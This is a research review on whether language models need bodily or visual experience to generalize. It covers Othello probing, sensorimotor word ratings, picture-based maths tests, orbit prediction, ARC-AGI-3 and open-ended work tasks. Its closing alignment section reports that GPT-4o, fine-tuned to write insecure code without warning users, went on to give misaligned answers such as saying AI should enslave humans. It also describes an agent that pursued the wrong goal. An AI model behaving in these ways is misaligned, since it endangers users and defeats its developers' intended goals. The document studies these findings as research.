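Researchers can learn more from models they train themselves or can compare in pairs than from a model's famous proof, which can't show how that model would have done after different training. Some look inside a network trained only on symbols to see whether it has formed anything like a picture or a sensation. Others compare models trained with images to similar models trained without them.

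### A board the network never saw

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 and C6, with an arbitrary token for each square. The data did not state that C5 is next to D5 or that discs have colours.

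The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens at C5, the white disc on D5 is trapped and turns black, and White can then reply at C4, C6 or E6. The list of moves contains only "C5", so the network has to keep track of D5 to predict these replies. It has no token for D5, because the four central squares are full from the start and never appear in any list.

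Othello-GPT's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open at C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%. This was a fairly easy test of generalization, since the four possible openings are mirror images or rotations of one another, and games with different openings can reach the same position.

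To find out whether the network stored the board, the researchers used a technique called probing:

1. They ran the network on part of a game and recorded its activations, the numbers that its units produce.
2. They noted whether each square was really black, white or empty at that point.
3. They trained a second, much smaller network, the probe, to predict the state of a square from the activations.
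4. They tested the probe on examples they had kept back.
5. They repeated all this with an untrained copy of Othello-GPT.

The test on an untrained copy matters because a probe might compute the board from traces of the moves. The best probes were wrong about roughly 26% of squares with the untrained copy and 1.7% with the trained network, so training had made the state of the board much easier to read off.

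A network could store the board without using it, so Li and colleagues also edited the activations until the probe's output for one square changed. In the example above, turning D5 back to white should make C6 illegal and B5, D3 and F5 legal. Over 1,000 such edits, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors against the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game could reach, and the predictions averaged 0.06 errors, so the network was applying the rules to positions unlike any in its training.

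Simpler probes, which only add up weighted activations, had failed in the original study. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that this was because the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. When the probe classified discs as the player's or the opponent's, a weighted sum was enough. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models and recovered the board layout from all of them with up to 99% accuracy.

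*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery to finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches a game in progress. Training on symbols can evidently produce a usable map of a small space. However, the rules of Othello determine everything about that space that matters to the game, much as axioms do in formal mathematics. The experiment also didn't include a network trained on images of the board, which might have needed far fewer than 20 million games.

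### Flowers, pasta and the use of the hands

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model can learn from text about the meanings of words like "flower", which no set of rules fixes. They took about 4,400 English words that people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven scales covered general qualities, such as how pleasant or concrete a word is. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body.

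The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. A model kept replying that it had no body, so they had to change one phrase to ask how far "human beings" experience each thing.

They then compared the ratings in three ways. One was to check, scale by scale, whether the model and the average person ranked the words in a similar order. For GPT-4 the correlation was 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm. Another was to ask whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as two people agree with each other. With four models and 18 scales, this gave 72 comparisons:

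| Type of scale | Comparisons | No sign that the model agreed less well than another person would |
|---|---|---|
| General qualities | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

All six of the successes on senses and movement were GPT-4's.

The remaining method compared words on several scales at once. For example, pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is closer to noodles once taste and appearance are included. Xu and colleagues measured the distances between words in this way and compared the models' distances with people's. The models matched people best on general qualities. The ChatGPT models did somewhat worse on the senses and much worse on movement, while Google's models did about equally badly on the senses and movement.

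Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor match on movement. People may seldom describe movements in writing, which better text could fix. Or understanding movement may depend on making the movements oneself, in which case better text would not be enough.

A later experiment suggests that further training on text can bring a model's sensorimotor representations much closer to people's. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of about 2,400 words, without sensors or new images. For words not used in this training, the match between the model's arrangement of words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training only on Dutch sensory ratings even improved its English ratings of movement, from 0.11 to 0.35. The model had probably already picked up much of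 the relevant information and needed to learn how to use it. But the new ratings also came from people with bodies, so this is another case of a model inheriting bodily experience through symbols.

The improvement also carried over poorly from one kind of task to another, though it did carry over between languages. When Wu, Conde and colleagues presented the training material as questions and answers, the model's ratings hardly improved.

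Xu and colleagues also tested whether training on images helped, by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM. Only GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on scales closely related to vision in people's ratings, such as how easy something is to imagine. How closely a scale was related to vision explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's advantage across the scales, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's advantage over PaLM.

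There are good reasons to doubt that images caused the improvement. The newer model in each pair differed from the older one in many other ways. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) found that three multimodal models rated the visual qualities of words no better than the other models it tested.

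### What comes to mind

Newer models are better at rating words, but they still differ from people when they can answer freely. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the models rated nouns on 14 scales, the best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, close to the estimated ceiling of 0.87. Larger models did better.

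The researchers then asked the models to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social matters, and associations between words. They checked whether the models drew on each category for the same nouns as people did. The best correlation was 0.38, against a ceiling of about 0.97. Models gave more word associations than people and mentioned feelings less often. Neither larger models nor models trained on images closed the gap with people.

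Another language model sorted most of the answers, but the results hardly changed when two of the researchers sorted some by hand. The models' answers also resembled one another more than they resembled people's, so the difference was not specific to one company's model.

Chlapanis and colleagues also found features inside two small models from Google's Gemma family whose activity correlated with people's ratings of how strongly they connect nouns with the senses and emotions. Most of the correlations were between 0.6 and 0.8. Features for space, quantity and time matched the ratings less well. Those scales are the closest to mathematics, but how strongly people connect a noun with quantity has little to do with whether a model can count.

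All these studies measure how closely models resemble people, whereas the claim about generalization concerns how well models solve new problems. A model might incorrectly estimate how much people use their hands with a flower and still be excellent at geometry.

### Training with images

Researchers can test whether training on images improves performance by giving the same written questions to a model trained with images and one trained without them. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if the two models show no measurable difference, there is little reason to claim that grounding matters for those questions.

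For *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), Yang, Wang and colleagues wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining a scene or a sensation. One asks what shape results from folding a rectangle so that its top and bottom edges meet. Another asks whether your elbows are higher than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. The study tested 30 models, and in four cases it compared a text model with a vision-language model built from it by adding visual training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

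| Text model | Version with visual training | Text model's score | Score with visual training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-1.6 | 38.3 | 41.6 | 3.4 |
| Mistral-7B | LLaVA-1.6 | 43.0 | 45.6 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-VL | 49.4 | 51.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | Qwen2-VL | 62.3 | 63.9 | 1.6 |

The average gain was 2.3 points, which Yang and colleagues describe as no clear advantage. All four models improved, and by slightly more on visual questions (2.7 points on average) than on questions about sound, touch, taste and smell (1.4). But visual training also included extra text practice, which could explain gains this small. Wu, Wu and colleagues ruled out that explanation in their experiment with blank filler and still found a gain on spatial problems, so images plausibly give a modest benefit.

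The spatial questions were the hardest for every kind of model. In one, the model had to say which way the lower half of the digit 3 opens after a horizontal cut through the middle. The correct answer is left. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered upwards, although it had the best overall score among the models (69%, against 86% for people). Further training on such questions raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 58% to 79%, but it averaged only 67% on geometry, symbols and body positions, where people averaged 91%. Today's models are much stronger, so these scores are out of date.

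Yang and colleagues say visual training helps only a little because the images are mostly still pictures with captions, which rarely show what happens when someone folds or turns an object. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys other explanations for models' weaknesses in basic skills, such as holding information in mind. Some researchers blame the design of the networks or training them to predict the next token. Others point out that children develop these skills by acting in the world, while language models learn passively from text.

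Adding captioned photographs to a text model's training doesn't give it a body, so the small gains in the table are weak evidence about what touch and movement might add.

### A million questions about pictures

More demanding visual training seems to have larger effects. In *Long Grounded Thoughts*, Acuna, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated over a million questions about images, with long written solutions, and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. On CV-Bench, which tests spatial relations in two and three dimensions, the best version scored 82.3%, up from 74.5%. It also improved on three other visual tests and got slightly worse on a fifth.

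Training on these image questions also helped with tasks without images. A related model improved by 3.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of reasoning in text. This looks like evidence that learning to reason about pictures strengthens reasoning in general.

But the improvement may have come from the written solutions rather than the pictures. A vision-language model wrote the beginning of each solution, then a language model that had only a caption of the picture continued it. These continuations often included intermediate goals, checks of earlier steps and backtracking from mistakes. When Acuna and colleagues trained on the short beginnings alone, the results were worse than when they trained on answers without reasoning. Only the long solutions, which included the continuations, helped. Training a second model on the same questions and solutions, but with every picture blank, could show what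 the pictures contributed.

### Taking the picture away

Other experiments remove the picture from the problem instead of changing the training. In *MathSight*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) collected 661 university-level problems that come with figures. Most are in calculus. The problems came from a company's unpublished documents, so they are unlikely to be in the models' training data. The researchers tested two vision-language models with and without the figures, along with text-only models from the same families. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

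| Model and input | Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, no figure | 50.5 | 61.7 |
| Vision-language model, with figure | 40.9 | 33.7 |
| Text-only model, with a caption | 28.7 | 25.4 |
| Text-only model, no caption | 24.1 | 24.7 |

Both vision-language models did better without the figure. Wang and colleagues conclude that such models rely mainly on text and may treat figures as noise. If a model can solve half the problems without the figures, the text of many problems must contain enough information to solve them. A model that reads figures badly could then score lower by using them.

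The results in the right-hand column may be unreliable, because it is hard to believe that a 3-billion-parameter model could solve 62% of these problems without figures when GPT-5 solved only 45% with them. If something went wrong in that part of the test, the larger model's result is also in doubt. Wang and colleagues removed the figures only when testing Qwen models, so we don't know whether other companies' models would also do better without figures.

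The same table can also support the opposite conclusion. Without any figure or caption, the larger vision-language model solved about twice as many problems as the text-only model. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on images taught it something that helps even without an image. Other differences in training could also explain the gap, but anyone citing the first two rows as evidence against visual experience should also consider the last one.

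Wang and colleagues also redrew every figure by hand and photographed printed copies. For about 82% of the problems, GPT-5 was either right with all three versions or wrong with all three. They take this consistency as a sign that models "read" the figures without seeing them. But all three versions contain the same information, so a person who understood the figure would be consistent too. A more revealing test would change a detail that affects the correct answer, such as which of two lengths is greater, and check whether the model's answer changes.

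### Turning the words into pictures

Yuan, Yan and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *GSM8K-V*. They turned problems from GSM8K, a well-known set of primary-school word problems, into pictures. In one problem, Violetta has $20 and needs five crayons at $2 each, so she will have 20 − 5 × 2 = 10 dollars left. In the picture version, the solver has to count the crayons, read the price on a sign and realise from the sequence of scenes that Violetta is buying them. GSM8K-V contains 1,319 problems, with about four pictures each.

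Of the 34 models tested, 27 solved more than 90% of the problems when given them in words. Gemini 3 Pro did best on the picture versions, solving 59%, down from 96% in words. GPT-5 fell from 95% to 30%. People solved 91% of the picture versions, so most of the pictures were clear enough.

Yuan and colleagues infer that the models depend on the explicit symbols in text and lack a deeper understanding that would work in any medium. But in their own error analysis, the models mostly miscounted or misread what was in the pictures, or missed what the scenes implied. Arithmetic mistakes were not a major cause of the errors. A blind mathematician who understands subtraction would also score close to zero on the picture version, so a low score doesn't by itself show a lack of mathematical understanding.

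Gemini 3 Pro has a generalization gap of about 37 points if we treat the written problems as familiar and the pictures as unfamiliar. However, all the models in this test had trained on images, so symbol-only training can't explain the gap. One of them, VL-Rethinker-7B, had extra training in visual mathematics, which raised its scores by about seven points on three tests that use diagrams and similar figures. The improvement didn't carry over to the picture stories, where its score fell by 0.6 points.

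In GSM8K-V, the models were given pictures and could not use them well. This does not show that a lack of visual training harms mathematical performance. For that, a model trained without images would have to do worse, on problems that both can read, than a matched model trained with them.

### Pictures of one's own

In all these tests, the models used pictures that someone else had made, whereas the mathematicians who wrote to Hadamard described images that they produced themselves and changed as they thought. A closer parallel would be a model that draws a figure while working on a problem, looks at it and redraws it. AlphaGeometry does something similar when it adds a point to a figure, but it does so in text.

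A fair test would compare two models with the same training. One could draw as it reasoned, and the other would use the same amount of computing to write. Having the second model write coordinates would make the test stricter, because a list of points can contain everything in a simple figure. Both models would attempt geometry problems that resemble their training and others that don't. If accuracy fell less on the unfamiliar problems for the model that draws, spatial imagery would have a benefit that written symbols did not provide.

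## Tests on unfamiliar problems, inside and outside mathematics

In most tests of generalization, researchers change problems that a model can solve and measure how far its score falls. These tests don't compare two kinds of training.

### Small kiwis and moved boundaries

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) altered problems from the primary-school set GSM8K. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Adding that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average doesn't change the total, but some language models subtracted the five and answered 185. With irrelevant remarks of this kind, GPT-4o's score fell from 95% to 63%, and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 95% to 77%, which are generalization gaps of about 32 and 18 points. When only names and numbers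 were changed, GPT-4o lost less than one point.

School problems rarely contain a number that the solver doesn't need, so a learner can pick up the habit of using them all. The kiwi error may therefore not come from lacking a body, even though anyone who pictures the pile can see that a small kiwi still counts. Children have this habit too. In 1979 researchers in Grenoble told primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the pupils worked out an answer from the two numbers.

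Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made harder changes in *MATH-Perturb*. They rewrote 279 difficult competition problems in two ways, one that left the original method usable and one that did not.

| Version | Find the smallest value of | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | x + 9/x, where x is positive | 6, at x = 3 |
| Simple change | x + 16/x, where x is positive | 8, at x = 4 |
| Hard change | x + 9/x, where x is at least 4 | 6.25, at x = 4 |

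A solver who has learned to double the square root of the number on top gets the first two right and gives 6 for the third. On the hard changes, o1-mini lost about 16 points and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 lost about 13. The hard versions may also be more difficult in themselves, which would lower even the score of a solver who had memorized nothing.

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen models by reinforcement learning on computer-generated problems, then tested them on three kinds of unfamiliar problem. The training helped a good deal with harder problems of the same type, less with problems that combined skills the models had practised separately, and hardly at all with problems that needed a new method.

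All these results are for models from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's October batch of open problems suggests that the best current models can handle much more novel problems, because a model cannot have memorized a solution that nobody had found. But OpenAI did not publish a score on comparable familiar problems, so we can't calculate G for that model. None of the three altered-problem studies compared training with and without experience of space.

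### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A network can also predict new cases well without having found the rule behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated planetary orbits from 10 million solar systems. The network received only the coordinates of each sun and its planets at regular intervals, and had to predict the next ones. It predicted them extremely well, even for solar systems it had never seen. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that each planet would stay where it was.

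The network could have made these forecasts by working out the pull of gravity, or just by continuing the curve so far. To find out which, the researchers asked for something that follows from Newton's law but that the network had never had to produce. The law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is now a constant of nature. The test went as follows:

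1. Take the network that predicts positions and train it a little further to output forces, showing it only a small share of the correct ones.
2. Let it fill in the missing forces.
3. Search for a simple formula that fits its answers.
4. Repeat this with a comparison method that receives the true masses, positions and velocities.

The answers in step 2 depend on the network's inductive bias. A network that already relied on Newton's law would need very little data, because if the pull on a planet is 36 units at distance 1, it must be 9 at distance 2 and 4 at distance 3.

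The network predicted forces poorly, even for our own solar system. In a larger test, the researchers fitted a formula to its predicted forces for each of five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not include distance. The comparison method led to Newton's law every time. It was given the masses, an advantage that Vafa and colleagues partly offset by giving the network two correct forces from every solar system in the test.

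They also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had presumably read about Newton's law many times. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the matching forces for ten of them, without being told that these numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The trial covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now well behind the best.

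The same kind of test complicates the earlier findings about Othello. Vafa and colleagues gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network on 100 labelled examples. If the network relies on a representation of the board, it should give the same label to two games that reach the same position by different moves. A network that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 out of 1, and one without that training scored 0.71. Further tests suggested that the Othello-trained network tended to group together positions that allow the same next moves, which is enough to predict a legal move.

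Yet learning to predict moves did help networks with other questions about the board. Their accuracy at judging which colour had more discs rose from 75% to 96%. The map of the board that Li and colleagues found inside Othello-GPT can therefore be useful for new tasks, even if networks don't use it by default when they have little information.

### What it took to find the force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, suggests why the orbit network failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were therefore no more related for the network than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The follow-up found that even after training on 20 billion tokens, the network had only an imprecise map of space. Without accurate distances, it could hardly work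 out a force that depends on them.

In a simplified version of the experiment, they made three changes:

- They gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby points looked similar.
- They added small random errors to the positions during training, so that the network learned not to let its own errors build up.
- They let it see only the last two positions instead of the last 100.

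After the first two changes, the network made good predictions, but by fitting ellipses, much as Kepler had. The researchers could read the dimensions of each ellipse from the network's activations almost perfectly. They could read the force with similar accuracy only after the third change.

Two positions are enough because a planet with no force on it covers the same distance in the same direction at every step. If one of its coordinates goes from 10 to 13, the next value should be 16. If it turns out to be 15.9, something has pulled the planet back by 0.1. In general,

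next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse, so it has to compute the acceleration, which depends on the force.

These results support the inductive-bias argument for the body. A child could plausibly learn from moving around that nearby places are alike and that what happens next depends on what is happening now. But Liu and colleagues supplied the same assumptions by changing a few settings. The network that fitted ellipses also predicted orbits more accurately, since a curve through 100 points is less sensitive to errors than a calculation from two, so training on prediction alone did not favor learning the force. Having a body does not guarantee finding the force either. Kepler found the ellipses without explaining them, which Newton did decades later.

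Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would perform better in situations completely unlike its training, but they did not test this. One test would be to add a second sun. The orbits would no longer be ellipses, but the law of force would be the same.

### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests, devised by the researcher François Chollet, are spatial puzzles whose rules the solver has not met before. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. The third version consists of small games. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model receives a 64 × 64 grid of numbers that stand for colours, and a list of legal actions. It has to discover by trial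 what the actions do and what counts as winning. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people can solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March. Scores published by ARC Prize and by Zeng and colleagues soon weakened what had looked like strong evidence that solving unfamiliar spatial problems requires a body.

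| 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning retained | 99.9 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7 |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100 |

GPT-6.2 scores 95.8% on the second version. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a study in which people with no training could solve all of that version's tasks. The winning score in the annual competition on it rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

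People can solve all the games, but not necessarily the same person each time. The standard for the third version came from about 500 members of the public. For each level, it is the median number of actions among those who completed it, which makes it demanding because it leaves out everyone who failed. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra still needed fewer actions than people on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average.

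Much of the earlier weakness came from forgetting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at two-dimensional puzzle games when it had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Its score tripled when the test setup let it keep its reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Zeng and colleagues had the same model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. This raised the model's score on the public games from 13% to 95% without new training, although they reran the weakest games and kept the better result for each.

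The models also seem to have solved these spatial problems largely with symbols. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for shortening one of the mechanisms on the screen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 wrote equations for reflections. For a mirror along column 10, such an equation would send column c to column 20 − c, so a block in column 7 belongs in column 13, which a person would probably find just by looking.

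Comparing models makes it even harder to blame the missing body. We can treat the first version of ARC-AGI as familiar and the third as unfamiliar. The model Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 on the first and 2.55 on the third, a drop of about 94 points. GPT-6.2 scored 98.5 on the first and 100 on the third, a gain of 1.5 points. Neither model has a body, so something else must explain the difference. It might partly be the test setup, which ARC Prize's table does not list for each model.

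The games may also have become more familiar. Developers have had public examples since March and could have trained their models on many similar games, though not on the hidden ones used for scoring. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### From mathematics to other reasoning

If competence in mathematics generalizes well, training on mathematics should also improve other kinds of reasoning. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* They compared models trained on mathematics in five ways with similar models that had not had that training. Two methods extended a model's general training, one with mathematical text and the other with millions of questions and answers from science and mathematics. Two others used worked solutions, one with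 short solutions and the other with long ones in which the solver checks and corrects itself. The fifth was reinforcement learning.

The table shows one model for each method. LogiQA is a test of logical reasoning in words.

| Training on mathematics | Other reasoning tests on which the model improved | Change on LogiQA (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical text | 6 of 8 | +1.0 |
| Science and mathematics questions | 4 of 8 | −3.2 |
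| Short solutions | 2 of 8 | −2.1 |
| Long solutions | 6 of 6 | +7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 of 4 | +9.1 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the models in the last two started out much larger and stronger. But Zhou and colleagues also ran a better-controlled comparison. They took 1,000 questions with long solutions, most of them mathematical, had GPT-4o rewrite the solutions more briefly, and trained a copy of the same model on each set. The copy trained on the long solutions improved on five of the six other tests, while the copy trained on the short ones got worse on five.

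Since the questions were the same, the benefit must have come from the way the solutions were written. After the model was trained on the long solutions, its answers on LogiQA grew from about 400 tokens to nearly 3,900. It had apparently learned to work at greater length and check its work, which is useful in any subject. Long solutions were also the only ones that helped in the experiment by Acuna and colleagues with questions about pictures.

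This is real transfer from mathematics, and it occurred without a body. However, every test in the study had answers that a program could mark, so the results do not show whether mathematical training helps with work that has no answer key.

### Work that no program can grade

Epoch AI has tested models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that ordinary benchmarks are often limited to easily graded tasks, and that developers sometimes train models for them. Epoch AI instead holds the models to the standards it expects of human work. In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65%.

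The next round, in November, covered six models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard for an employee on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

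On Epoch AI's tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra again scored 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of ordinary benchmarks. Skill in mathematics is not a good guide to these scores either. GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower even though its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had set a record in mathematics, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

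Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One organisation's work is a narrow basis for such a general claim, and the graders knew what they wanted from colleagues. Still, models that can settle mathematical problems that defeated experts for decades did not do research work to the standard of an ordinary researcher.

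Kucharski's *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* gives a historical reason to expect this kind of trouble. In 1794 Prussia adopted a legal code of more than 17,000 articles, meant to cover every possible case. It left technical terms undefined and many situations unaddressed, so judges had to rely on their own interpretation. A proof assistant never has this problem, because someone has defined every term before it starts.

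### A missing body or missing feedback

One explanation for models' weakness in open-ended work is that they lack a body. On this view, people learn what matters, and when an idea isn't working, by acting in the world and experiencing the consequences. The other explanation is that developers have no automatic way to reward good open-ended work. AlphaProof practised on about 80 million formal problems, and Lean checked its attempts automatically. At an hour per plan, an expert working full-time would need about 40,000 years to grade 80 million research plans.

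In their simplest forms, the two explanations make different predictions about two kinds of task.

| Task | Prediction if the body is what's missing | Prediction if feedback is what's missing | Results for leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal, checkable | Strong | Strong | Strong in formal proof |
| Spatial, checkable | Weak | Strong | 97% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Verbal, not checkable | Strong | Weak | Below standard in Epoch AI's research tasks |
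| Spatial, not checkable | Weak | Weak | Little evidence beyond design work |

The results in the second and third rows fit the missing-feedback explanation better. The main exception is the school problems turned into pictures, though poor perception alone may explain the low scores there. ARC-AGI-3 avoids the perception problem by supplying the picture as numbers, which also means that it tests much less than a body provides, since nothing in it has weight or resists a push.

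Someone who thinks the body matters could object that the third row is too simple. If judgement about people and priorities comes from a lifetime of experience, a being without a body should be weak at planning research even though the task is verbal. Song and colleagues describe studies in which models gave contradictory moral judgements when a question was slightly reworded, and contrast this with how people develop moral reasoning through experience. But this version of the bodily explanation predicts weakness in almost any open-ended work, as does the missing-feedback explanation, so Epoch AI's results can't distinguish between the two.

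The two explanations also overlap, because a body provides feedback. A child who stacks blocks badly finds out at once, without anyone grading the attempt. A simulated world could give a model the same kind of correction, as Zahavy proposes for physics, but the model would not learn from it whether a research question was worth asking. People learn that partly from other people, and a model could in principle learn it from their comments too.

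Claude's progress on Epoch AI's tasks is some evidence that this is possible. If the two rounds were equally difficult, Claude improved by 17 points between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, though neither version has a body. GPT's score did not change over the same period, so new models do not always improve on these tasks.

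## What follows for AI alignment

The danger claim is that a system whose competence fails on unfamiliar problems is also less safe. A lack of bodily intuition could make a system misjudge harms that nobody has described to it. The same lack could also leave gaps in the written rules that people check the system against, or weaken its judgement in work that no program can grade, including AI safety research. Each of these problems could have other causes, and giving the system a body would help only if the lack of one is the cause.

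### Knowing pain only from text

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system whether it may use a new scanner that holds patients still for three hours. Anyone who has sat through a long flight knows that staying in one position starts to hurt. A model trained only on text has to work this out from what people have written about flights, plaster casts and bedsores. It may judge theft and assault well, because people have written a lot about them, but still miss the harm in an arrangement nobody has described. Xu and colleagues found that models' word ratings matched people's least well on movement, which makes such a mistake more plausible.

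There is little direct evidence either way. Song and colleagues describe models that give contradictory moral judgements when questions are reworded. Rewording tests whether a model is consistent, but it doesn't make bodily experience any more relevant to the answer. A better test, which nobody seems to have run, would compare two matched models, only one of them trained in a physical or simulated world. Both would judge harms that people often write about and equally serious harms that they rarely mention. If the argument is right, the model with experience of a world should lose less accuracy on the rarely mentioned harms.

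Some evidence comes from people born with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition in which injuries don't cause the pain they normally would. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?*, asked a small group of them to judge how much pain other people were in. The group rated situations described in words much as other people did, and saw pain in faces just as readily. But when they watched videos of painful events without seeing or hearing the victim react, their ratings were lower and varied more than other people's.

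These people had evidently learned a good deal about pain from others. Never having felt it themselves seems to have mattered mainly when they had no one's reaction to guide them. The hospital also has no reactions to go on before the first patient uses the scanner. Even without that guidance, the people in the study with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings, so some of them could partly make up for never having felt pain. The comparison with a language model is imperfect, because these people could still feel pressure, tiredness and fear.

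Alignment also requires more than judging harm accurately. A system has to use that judgement to avoid harm, and having a body does not ensure that it will. Torturers, for example, have bodies and use their knowledge of what hurts to cause pain.

### The wrong goal in a visible world

A learner with something like sight and movement can still acquire the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent saw the screen, controlled the character and was rewarded for touching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

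"Get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward on every training level, so nothing in the training favoured one over the other. Better vision would not have changed that. But when the researchers placed the coin at random in as few as 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

Hunger would soon correct an animal that made the same mistake and ran past its food, but only because the animal keeps learning. The agent's training was over by the time the coin moved, so hunger would not have helped it unless the hunger could still change its behaviour.

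Language models can go wrong in the opposite way, by generalizing too broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which it answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. Afterwards, about 20% of its answers to a set of questions unrelated to programming were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

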